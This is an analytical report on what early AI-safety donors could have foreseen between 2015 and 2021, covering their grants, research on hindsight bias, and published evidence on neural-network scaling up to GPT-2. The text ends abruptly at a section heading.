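# What was knowable about AI scaling and the course of AI labs when safety funders made their early bets, 2015 to 2021

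## The early bets and what it means for something to be knowable

Between 2015 and 2021, a few donors spent money to try to make advanced artificial intelligence safer. They worried that AI systems might one day match people at most mental work, and that such systems could do catastrophic harm, by accident or through misuse. Some of the money went to academics and small research charities. The largest sums went to organisations that were building advanced AI, above all OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later became the company behind ChatGPT.

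People have argued about those bets ever since, and much of the argument is about what the funders could have foreseen. By 2021 it was fairly clear that AI systems improved as developers made them larger and spent more on computing, and that the expense was pushing labs towards big investors. It is harder than it seems to judge whether a donor could have predicted either development in 2015 or in March 2017, because everyone who asks now knows what happened.

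### The donors and what they paid for

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), but this report uses the old name because it fits the period better. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave as an individual. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, in 2014. In 2015 the institute was run entirely by volunteers and passed donors' money on to researchers.

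The bets that matter most here are these:

- January 2015: Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial, as Galef (2015) reported in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*.
- July 2015: The institute chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.
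- August 2015: Open Philanthropy formally awarded its share of that round, $1,186,000, a figure that comes with its date from Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*.
- December 2015: OpenAI launched with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and announced donor commitments of $1 billion, in a text that survives in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI announced* (2015). Musk later testified that he gave $38 million, as Legum (2026) reported in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*.
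- 2016: Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. It had strong reservations about the research, as it recalled in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017).
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board. The case in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) rested on a partnership with the laboratory more than on the research the money would buy.
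- October 2017: Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years.
- 2019 and 2020: Two further grants to MIRI followed, of $2,652,500 and $7,703,750.
- May 2021: Tallinn led a $124 million investment round in Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees had founded.

Open Philanthropy was paying for both theory, at MIRI, and a place inside a laboratory, OpenAI. Its four general grants to MIRI add up to about $14.6 million, a little under half of its single grant to OpenAI.

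The $1 billion in the list seems to far exceed what OpenAI's nonprofit received. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce a much larger figure so as not to sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, according to an email in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI (2024) disclosed that the nonprofit ended up with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 3% of the announced billion but more than a fifth of the money that seems to have arrived, so a reader of the public announcement would have badly underestimated how much the grant mattered.

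### Networks, compute and power laws

The technical half of the question is about neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules that somebody wrote out. To continue a sentence, the network turns the opening words into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the parameters in successive layers, and produces a probability for every possible next word. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless.

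Training fixes that by comparing each guess with the word that really came next, calculating how wrong the guess was, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The software repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Researchers call the measure of error the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process. A network with twice as many parameters needs roughly twice the compute to get through the same data, and training on more data also takes more compute.

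Much of what follows depends on how loss falls as compute rises. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Take an invented case in which ten times the compute always cuts the loss by 10%:

| Training compute (first run = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 3.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 |

The loss is 4 × C^(−0.046), where C is the compute relative to the first run. On a chart where both axes go up by multiples, the points lie on a straight line, which anyone can extend with a ruler. Large reductions in loss would be expensive, since halving it from 4 to 2 would take nearly four million times the original compute.

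Even someone with such a chart cannot be sure that the line will continue on the same path beyond the last measurement, or tell from the loss what a system will be able to do. A donor could therefore accept every measured point and still doubt that bigger networks would lead to anything important.

### Probability, date and access

A development is called knowable here if a careful person, using the evidence available at the time and a reasonable amount of effort, could have given it a substantial probability. That probability can be below 50%. A donor who sees a one-in-five chance that a charity will turn into a company has good reason to raise the matter before sending $30 million. A development can also be knowable and never happen.

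What a funder could know depended on the date and on the funder's access to information. Evidence accumulated quickly over these six years, so a view that was eccentric in 2015 could be ordinary by 2021. The public record consists of the papers, blog posts and company announcements that anyone could read at the time. Network knowledge is unpublished information that a funder could get by asking advisers, friends or grantees. Private knowledge stayed with a laboratory's leaders and came out only later, often through lawsuits.

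Open Philanthropy's network was unusually close to OpenAI. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced its grant to OpenAI. Dario Amodei had also helped its staff review the 2015 applications to the Future of Life Institute, according to Open Philanthropy's write-up of its grant to the institute. It would be too lenient to judge such a funder only by what a newspaper reader could have known, but unfair to assume it knew everything that surfaced in court years later.

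OpenAI's turn away from being a pure charity shows how much the levels can differ. According to a timeline that OpenAI later published, Musk set up a for-profit corporation for it in September 2017, and that autumn he and the other leaders fell out over who would own and control it. The public learned of a new structure in March 2019, when OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would contain a "capped-profit" company, one that limits what investors can earn. For about eighteen months, a handful of people knew from their own dealings that OpenAI might well become for-profit, while outsiders could only infer it from general considerations such as cost. A funder with friends at the laboratory could learn more than other outsiders, depending on whom it asked and how frank they were.

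What a funder could know also depended on the date. The quarrel over ownership came months after the March 2017 grant, so a donor could not have discovered it beforehand, and at most could have found reasons to expect something like it. After the grant, Karnofsky's seat on the board changed what Open Philanthropy could learn, so it had different access in October 2017 than in February.

OpenAI published its timeline while defending against a lawsuit by Musk. A jury decided against Musk in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The timeline's dates for incorporations and resignations are easy to check and probably accurate, but its statement that Musk demanded "absolute control" is one side's description of an argument.

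### What knowing the ending does to judgement

The main danger in judging what was knowable is hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003.

He gave students about 150 words on an unfamiliar episode, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how probable each of four endings had been. One group read only the description. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence presenting one of the endings as true, a different ending for each group, so three of the four were told something false. Students given no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Students told, falsely, that the Gurkas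 had won put the probability of that ending at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students given no ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several episodes, and in every one the average probability was higher among students told that the ending had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one group of students, those who believed the British had won rated that fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1. Fischhoff quoted the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." A rising line in an old machine-learning paper can likewise seem more important now than it did when the paper was published.

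Trying to set aside knowledge of the ending helped little. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who had not known what happened. Those who knew an ending overestimated the likelihood the others had given it by 8.7 points on average. Anyone who now judges a donor of 2017 is in a similar position.

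People's memories of their own predictions are also unreliable. In early 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists three attempts to reproduce the 1975 work. One, with 890 people, succeeded, and two lower-profile attempts from 2024 and 2025 failed. But *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) counts more than 800 papers in the wider literature and reports the effect in medical diagnosis, labour disputes and responses to terrorist attacks. The direction of the bias seems fairly certain, but its size in any particular case is much less so.

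Fischhoff also expressed his results as odds. On average, telling people that an outcome had happened about doubled the odds they gave it. Applying this to AI forecasts is a guess, since students reading about Nepal are very different from grantmakers. If it does apply, an outcome that now seems to have had an even chance would have looked like roughly a one-in-three chance at the time.

Some of the change in view is legitimate. Fischhoff accepted that an outcome can teach a person something true about how the world works, and the success of large language models did teach people something about the ideas behind them. The mistake is to treat that lesson as if it had been available before the models succeeded.

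An experiment about a flood is closer to the donors' situation because it concerns a precaution that somebody decided against. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, had 76 Stanford students listen to half an hour of testimony about a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge through the winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cause $1 million of damage. The students had to judge whether the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%, the level at which the precaution would be worth its cost.

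Some participants heard the evidence in a planning hearing, before any flood, and only 6 of 25 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. The rest heard nearly the same evidence in a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and the river had flooded a bakery, and 29 of 51 (56.9%) held the city liable. Everyone in the trial group had instructions to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. Half of them also heard the judge warn about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events might have gone. The warning made almost no difference, as 56.0% of those who heard it found the city liable, compared with 57.7% of the others.

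The sample is small, and students are not a typical jury. Kamin and Rachlinski conceded that a trial, unlike a planning meeting, tends to centre on blame, and that they had left out the usual instruction on the burden of proof. Even so, most participants who judged the choice in hindsight condemned it, although three quarters of those who decided without hindsight had made the same choice.

Outcome bias is a separate fault, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decider knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found it even when they stated the odds. Their 20 students read about a man with heart disease whose doctor chose an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the doctor's decision scored 0.85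 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Both versions gave the same 8% risk, so a distorted probability can't explain the gap. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the study with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger gap, with scores of 1.81 when the man survived and 0.45 when he died.

A critic might correctly estimate that in 2017 OpenAI had, say, a 20% chance of going commercial, and so avoid hindsight bias, but still rate the grant lower because OpenAI did go commercial. An admirer can make the same mistake by rating a bet higher because the company prospered.

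Outcomes can legitimately help us judge decisions. Baron and Hershey pointed out that when an observer doesn't know what the decider knew, a bad result is fair evidence that the decider may have overlooked something. That evidence becomes less useful as records of what the decider knew become available. Many such records are now available for the bets of 2015 to 2021, so how those bets turned out should count for less than it did when outsiders had little else to go on.

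### Rules for reconstructing what people could have known

This report gives the most weight to dated documents. A grant write-up from 2015 is better evidence than an interview from 2025, for the reason shown in the Nixon study. For instance, Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of its 2015 grant that deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks, was "somewhat under-represented" among the funded projects. That would be hard to trust as a recollection from anyone who has since watched deep learning take over the field.

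It matters both when a document was written and when it became public. An email that Musk wrote in 2015 and OpenAI released in 2024 is good evidence of what Musk thought in 2015, but no evidence of what an outsider could have known then. It also matters who reviewed a document before publication. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page on the 2017 grant before it appeared, and the Future of Life Institute's staff reviewed theirs, so any doubts in those pages may be milder than the ones people voiced in private.

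Judging what was knowable requires counting failed predictions as well as successful ones. Somebody who wrote in 2016 that size was the key to AI looks prescient now, but how much attention that person deserved then depends on how many others were equally confident, with equally good arguments, about something else. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owned, as companies at the front of the field that were aiming at world-changing AI. It added that a third company, Vicarious, might belong with them, though it lacked the information to be confident. Vicarious never became a leading laboratory, and a robotics company under Google's parent bought it in 2022, so it is easy to overlook now, but a donor in 2017 had to take it seriously.

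The remaining rule is to ask what the same evidence would have suggested if things had gone the other way. Kamin and Rachlinski noticed that earlier attempts to reduce hindsight bias had worked when people had to state reasons for the outcomes that did not occur, whereas their own students were only invited to imagine some. So the exercise has to be explicit. OpenAI's founding announcement mentioned a billion dollars, but it also said OpenAI expected to "only spend a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". Historians quote the billion dollars, but if OpenAI had remained a modest research charity, they would quote the line about spending as an obvious early sign.

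Evidence should change a probability only to the extent that it was more likely under one future than under the other. Suppose a donor first thought OpenAI had a 10% chance of going commercial, and thought a billion-dollar pledge was three times as likely from a lab that would go commercial as from one that would stay a charity. The pledge should then have moved the donor's odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. If the pledge was equally likely either way, the donor should have stayed at 10%, however significant the pledge looks today.

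## Published experiments on scale before GPT-2

By the end of 2018, weeks before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, researchers had published a good deal about what happens when a neural network gets more data and computing power. Nearly all the important experiments came out after March 2017, when Open Philanthropy made its $30 million grant to OpenAI. They could have affected how Open Philanthropy used its seat on OpenAI's board, but not its decision to make the grant.

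### Learning curves from 1992 to 2017

A learning curve shows how a system's error on unfamiliar examples falls as it trains on more data. In the early 1990s, theorists tried to work out what shape the curve should have. They borrowed methods from statistical mechanics, the part of physics that predicts the average behaviour of enormous numbers of particles. A team at the Chinese search company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, reviewed this work. Shun-ichi Amari and others had concluded in 1992 and 1993 that the error should follow a power law:

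error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples and α is a constant that depends on the problem. Theorists derived values of −0.5, −1 or −2 for the exponent β, depending on their assumptions. An exponent of −0.5 also applies to estimating a coin's bias by counting heads, where four times as many tosses halve the typical error.

At Bell Labs in 1993, training a network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits could take three weeks, so researchers used such curves, drawn from short runs on small subsets, to predict how a design would do on the full set. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained several simple methods to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than", using larger and larger parts of a billion-word collection of text. The error kept falling, and the decline looked like another power law to Hestness and colleagues.

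"Deep Speech 2", a 2016 paper from Baidu, reported a third case, in speech recognition. The rate of wrong words fell along a power law as the researchers trained a network of 68 million parameters on more recordings. The paper's first author was Dario Amodei, later one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on the OpenAI grant, so before March 2017 Open Philanthropy could have asked someone who had seen the effect in his own work.

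The evidence on images was less encouraging then. In 2015 a group had trained networks on 100 million photographs from Flickr and found that performance at detecting objects levelled off. That finding stood until July 2017, when Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues tried again with 300 million images from Google's internal collection, in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. Software had labelled the images, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

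Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, then adapted each version to other tasks, such as finding objects in a scene. Performance rose by a similar number of points each time the data roughly tripled. On a standard detection test, the best version scored 37.4, compared with 34.3 for the same network trained on the usual million or so images. Larger networks gained more from the extra data, with a 152-layer network improving by about 3 points and a 50-layer one by 1.87. This suggested to them that the 2015 group's results had levelled off mainly because its networks were too small.

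This was good evidence for scale, but Sun and colleagues described it cautiously, as modest gains from exponential increases in data. Most of the other researchers they had asked expected some improvement, with diminishing returns. Both supporters and skeptics of scaling could cite the result as support.

### Baidu's measurements in four fields

The Baidu study came out in December 2017 and was much broader than anything before it. Hestness and colleagues took leading systems for translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character), image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each training set and cut it into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, so that the largest was a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. For each portion they trained networks of various sizes, kept the one that did best, and measured its error on held-back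 examples. The experiments took about 50 years of processing time on GPUs, the chips on which most networks train.

In every field, the error followed a power law over a wide range. The exponents for the main measures were between about −0.07 and −0.35, much closer to zero than theorists in the 1990s had predicted. The right-hand column below shows what some of these exponents imply.

| Field | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
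|---|---|---|
| Theory from the 1990s (a typical case) | −0.5 | 4 times as much |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.07 | 20,000 times |

The last row comes from solving k^(−0.07) = 1/2, where k is the multiple of the data needed to halve the loss. The answer is 2^(1/0.07), or about 2^14.3, which is close to 20,000. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the fields measure error in different ways, but the range is still striking. Halving a speech recogniser's mistakes required ten times as many recordings, while halving the loss of a word predictor trained on a billion words would have required 20 trillion words.

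The halving would also have needed a far bigger network. In most of the word models, the best number of parameters grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the data, so a model trained on 20,000 times the data would need about 1,000 times the parameters. Compute grows with the product of the two, so it would rise by a factor of about 20 million. Even unlimited data and compute might not achieve the halving, because nobody can predict every next word and the curve must flatten out somewhere. Hestness and colleagues had not reached that point in any real application, so they could not tell how far away it was.

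Their most surprising result was that better network designs moved the whole line down, but none that they tried made it steeper. Two kinds of language model, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network, had nearly the same exponent, even though they carry information from word to word in quite different ways. Deepening the LSTM from two layers to four made it about 1.5% worse but didn't change the slope. Two very different speech recognisers had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

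But they tried only a handful of designs, and all the language models were recurrent networks, which the field was about to abandon. The largest runs also drifted above the line. The researchers blamed poor settings and closed much of the gap by adjusting them, but a sceptic at the time could reasonably have suspected that the line was starting to bend. They could not test this much further because the largest networks were running out of memory and the longest runs already took six weeks.

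### A promise of progress or a warning about cost

An optimist could conclude from the Baidu study that a laboratory could plan its improvements by buying enough data and chips, instead of relying on new designs, which depended on what Hestness and colleagues called "unreliable epiphany". Even at an exponent of only −0.07, each tenfold increase in data should cut the loss by 15%.

A pessimist could conclude from the same exponent that language models were close to the limit of what anyone could afford. The researchers warned that such models would need "significantly more data" to improve much. The pessimistic view was still respectable years later. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, Rosenfeld (2021) wrote that an "unscalable computational cost" was holding the field back, and offered scaling laws as a way to design systems more economically.

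The flat slope also made good ideas more valuable, so the study is not clear evidence for scale over new ideas. At an exponent of −0.07, a design that cut the loss by 20% would help as much as training on 24 times as much data. Someone who believed that progress in AI depended on better ideas could have cited Baidu's curves in support.

Engineers noticed the paper fairly quickly. In March 2018 The Morning Paper, a blog that reviewed computer-science research, covered it in *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), after an investor's round-up of AI news had included it. The review called it "a really wonderful study", a line that Linux.com reprinted, and the data-science site KDnuggets republished the review in May. ETF Trends, a site about investment funds, carried Baidu's own summary. The Morning Paper concluded from the study that businesses should "search then scale",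 trying out designs on small data sets and then enlarging the best one.

By the spring of 2018, anyone who followed machine learning could easily find the Baidu study, but readers encountered it as advice on engineering and budgets. It was recognized as a founding document only later, so a donor in 2018 did not have that recognition as a guide. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, date the modern era of scaling laws from the Baidu study and the work OpenAI's researchers published in 2020.

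### OpenAI's count of training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published on 16 May, was the analysis that did reach people who worried about advanced AI. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote it. Hernandez had worked on forecasting at Open Philanthropy before joining OpenAI. According to the original text, which survives in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, compared with the 12-fold growth that Moore's law would have given with an 18-month doubling time. OpenAI later corrected the 3.5-month figure to 3.4 months.

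To get these figures, Amodei and Hernandez counted the arithmetic operations a network needs for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Where a paper gave too little detail, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, and assumed that the chips were busy about a third of the time. They measured the totals in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations a second. For AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Their chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, ended with a Go-playing system from DeepMind that had used nearly 2,000.

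Faster chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and, as OpenAI put it, "being willing to pay the economic cost of doing so". The hardware for the largest runs already cost several million dollars to buy. OpenAI thought the trend might last several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would end soon.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, one of two replies from people interested in AI risk, Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the biggest technology companies could afford such experiments for about four years. Government money and much cheaper chips might extend the trend to ten years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that the trend would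 continue for five years, which Carey considered bold.

Carey's figures implied a funding problem for OpenAI, which he did not discuss. If the trend held, in two to three years a single leading experiment would cost $1 billion, the entire sum OpenAI's donors had announced in 2015. By July 2018, someone using only public documents could have worked out that a laboratory living on donations would either fall behind or find another source of money. This conclusion was uncertain because it assumed that the trend would continue and that OpenAI would want to match it, but it was enough to justify a funder with a board seat asking OpenAI about the problem directly.

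In December, Garfinkel (2018) argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the figures might be bad news for anyone expecting rapid progress. People had already seen how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement had taken far more compute than they realised, each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought. The growth in compute was also less sustainable than they thought, so progress should slow when the money ran out. He noted that in other fields, such as drug development, people usually take fast-rising research costs as a bad sign, and he wanted a good reason to treat AI differently.

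One possible answer to this strong objection was that some threshold lay just ahead. Carey had considered one candidate, the compute needed to simulate eighteen years of human brain activity. On the median estimate, the trend would pass that point within three and a half years. But the estimates varied too widely to settle much. The lowest was about 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded without becoming generally intelligent, and the highest was hundreds of billions of times larger.

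By Baidu's curves, halving a word predictor's loss would take 20 million times more compute. At the tenfold yearly growth in OpenAI's trend, that increase would take a little over seven years. This falls in the middle of Carey's range for how long the trend could last, so here too a careful reader could not have told whether the loss would be halved.

### Games and new ideas

Someone who decided in 2018 to track compute would probably have followed AI research on games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and few AI results had been as admired. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It played about 2.5 million games against itself before it overtook the version that had beaten Lee. Carey used AlphaGo Zero as his reference point, asking whether general AI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet.

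AlphaGo Zero's success was good evidence for the value of compute, but in a different kind of system from the one that later mattered most. A Go program can generate unlimited training data for itself and has rules that define a win, unlike a program that writes letters or advises patients. A donor who extrapolated from the most impressive work of the period would have expected more agents that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, and might have paid little attention to programs that predicted text.

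There were also good reasons to think that ideas mattered more than size. OpenAI's own analysis included a list of recent advances that had needed very little compute. One was the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about one 20,000th of AlphaGo Zero's total. *Machine Learning Scaling*, an online bibliography that mostly collects successes, lists a 2016 paper as a negative result. In its experiments, shallow networks failed to match deep convolutional ones, the standard type for images, even with similar numbers of parameters.

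The field's habits also suggest that most specialists did not see scale as the main route to better AI. Sun and colleagues complained that researchers put enormous effort into engineering and settings and almost none into data. The largest standard set of labelled images had stayed at about a million for five years, while chips became more powerful and networks grew. If most specialists had believed in scale, someone would presumably have built a larger set sooner.

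### What a language model gained from lower loss

Any argument from these curves to powerful AI was weakest in its assumption that a lower loss was valuable. Customers want fewer errors in speech recognition, but better guesses at the next word are worth little in themselves, and Baidu's researchers had not tested whether their language models could do anything else.

OpenAI had published an early clue on 6 April 2017, days after Open Philanthropy's grant. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, solely to predict the next character. The network summarised the text it had read so far in 4,096 numbers, and the researchers fitted a simple classifier to those numbers to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones. The classifier scored 91.8% on a well-known test of film reviews,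 against a previous best of 90.2%, and could match earlier systems with a small fraction of the labelled examples.

One of the 4,096 numbers tracked sentiment. Used alone, it classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all of them together. The researchers could also make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that number's value. The team wrote in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that they were "very surprised", and suggested that large networks trained to predict the next step might learn useful concepts in general.

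The same paper contained discouraging results. On reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point with 10,000 times as many labelled examples, which the researchers called a "capacity ceiling". A simple method based on counting short phrases did slightly better. The network also did badly at judging whether two sentences about everyday scenes had related meanings. Radford and colleagues blamed much of this on training the network only on product reviews. The ceiling was also weak evidence about larger networks, because they had tested only one network. A later analysis, *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025), found that 100 of the network's neurons picked at random usually made a better classifier than the well-known sentiment neuron alone. This undermines the idea that a single neuron held what the network knew about sentiment, though it suggests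 that the network had learned about sentiment quite thoroughly.

In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues) introduced the Transformer. Earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning that they had to process the words of a sentence one at a time, in order. The Transformer instead uses a mechanism called attention to relate the words of a passage directly to one another, so many calculations can run at the same time during training. It beat the best existing English-to-German translation systems by more than 2 points on the standard measure of translation quality, and its English-to-French version set a record after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs.

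"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) presented the Transformer as a translation model that performed better and took less time to train. With hindsight, the saving in time matters more, because a design that uses many chips efficiently can be scaled up by a rich laboratory. An alert reader could have made that connection in 2017, but would have had few measurements of how Transformers improved with size.

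A year later OpenAI combined the two lines of work in the model now known as GPT-1. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a 12-layer Transformer to predict the next word or word fragment in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it briefly on labelled examples of each task. The model set records on 9 of 12 tests. It scored 86.5% on choosing the right ending for a short story from two options, up from the previous best of 77.6%. A version trained without the books averaged 59.9 across eight tests, compared with 74.7 for the full model.

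OpenAI's researchers also tested whether their language model got better at other tasks as its loss fell. They paused at intervals while training it on books and had it attempt tasks for which it had received no labelled examples. To judge a film review, for instance, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Performance rose steadily as training went on. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that improvements in the language model were "well correlated" with improvements on other tasks. Training had taken a month on one machine with eight GPUs, or about one petaflop/s-day, and OpenAI saw plenty of room to use more compute and data.

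This was the clearest public hint so far that better prediction brought broader ability, and it came fifteen months after the $30 million grant. It was only a hint, because the experiment followed networks through their training and did not compare larger ones with smaller ones. Without labelled examples the model often did poorly, and it was worse at answering questions than a crude program that looks for matching words. In October 2018 a Google team led by Jacob Devlin published BERT, a Transformer that also learned from unlabelled text, and compared versions with between 3 and 24 layers. The larger versions were better at predicting hidden words and scored higher on every task in the comparison, so by the end of 2018 a reader could have seen prediction and performance on language tasks improve together as networks grew. The tasks were narrow, though, and BERT still needed separate training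 for each of them.

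## GPT-2, the 2020 scaling laws and GPT-3

The language models of 2018 needed extra training for each new task. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could attempt many tasks without that extra training. It was a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, about thirteen times as many as GPT-1, trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI described the model's reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarising as "rudimentary" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

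The researchers got GPT-2 to do these tasks by choosing the text it had to continue. To get a summary, they gave it an article followed by "TL;DR:", which people online write before a summary. To get a translation, they gave it several sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its translation, then a new sentence and another equals sign, so that the most likely continuation was a translation.

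GPT-2 set records on seven of eight tests of pure prediction, VentureBeat reported. Its results on other tasks were mixed. In the technical paper, Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues reported that it scored 55 out of 100 on answering questions about a passage, which matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5 on the standard scale, compared with 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

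Radford and colleagues also compared four sizes of the model, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and performance generally rose with size. The largest answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, more than five times the rate of the smallest. It also had not fully fitted its training text, which suggested that a larger model would do better. The comparison was better evidence that size itself helped than anything in the GPT-1 paper. But 4.1% is a low score, so readers who cared more about the level than the trend had little reason to be impressed.

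### How people read GPT-2

Much of the public argument about GPT-2 was over OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model at first because it worried about misuse. OpenAI released the smallest version in February 2019, the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million one in August and the full model in November, along with an updated edition of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). People still disagreed about the staged release years later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

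Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thought OpenAI had advertised a fairly ordinary advance as a danger, and titled his response "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". In a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (latkes, 2019), one reader found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea". The lack of a new idea would have excited someone who believed in scale, and it did excite the blogger Scott Alexander. He argued that GPT-2 had picked up skills nobody had set out to teach it, and that a much better predictor might pick up many more.

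In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published tests of GPT-2 on sentences that required everyday knowledge, such as what happens when someone drops matches on a pile of logs. GPT-2 often failed, and Marcus concluded that predicting words was the wrong way to achieve understanding. His examples were accurate, but they covered only one model, and only tests of larger models could show whether the failures came from the method or from GPT-2's size.

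GPT-2 was also cheap. By the end of May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model called GROVER, and training its largest version cost about $25,000. From these two models alone, an outsider could not have concluded that language research would soon be too expensive for a charity. But the big companies were moving quickly. Nvidia announced a language model with 8.3 billion parameters in August 2019, Google one with 11 billion in October, and Microsoft one with 17 billion in February 2020.

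### Sutton's essay and Rosenfeld's formula

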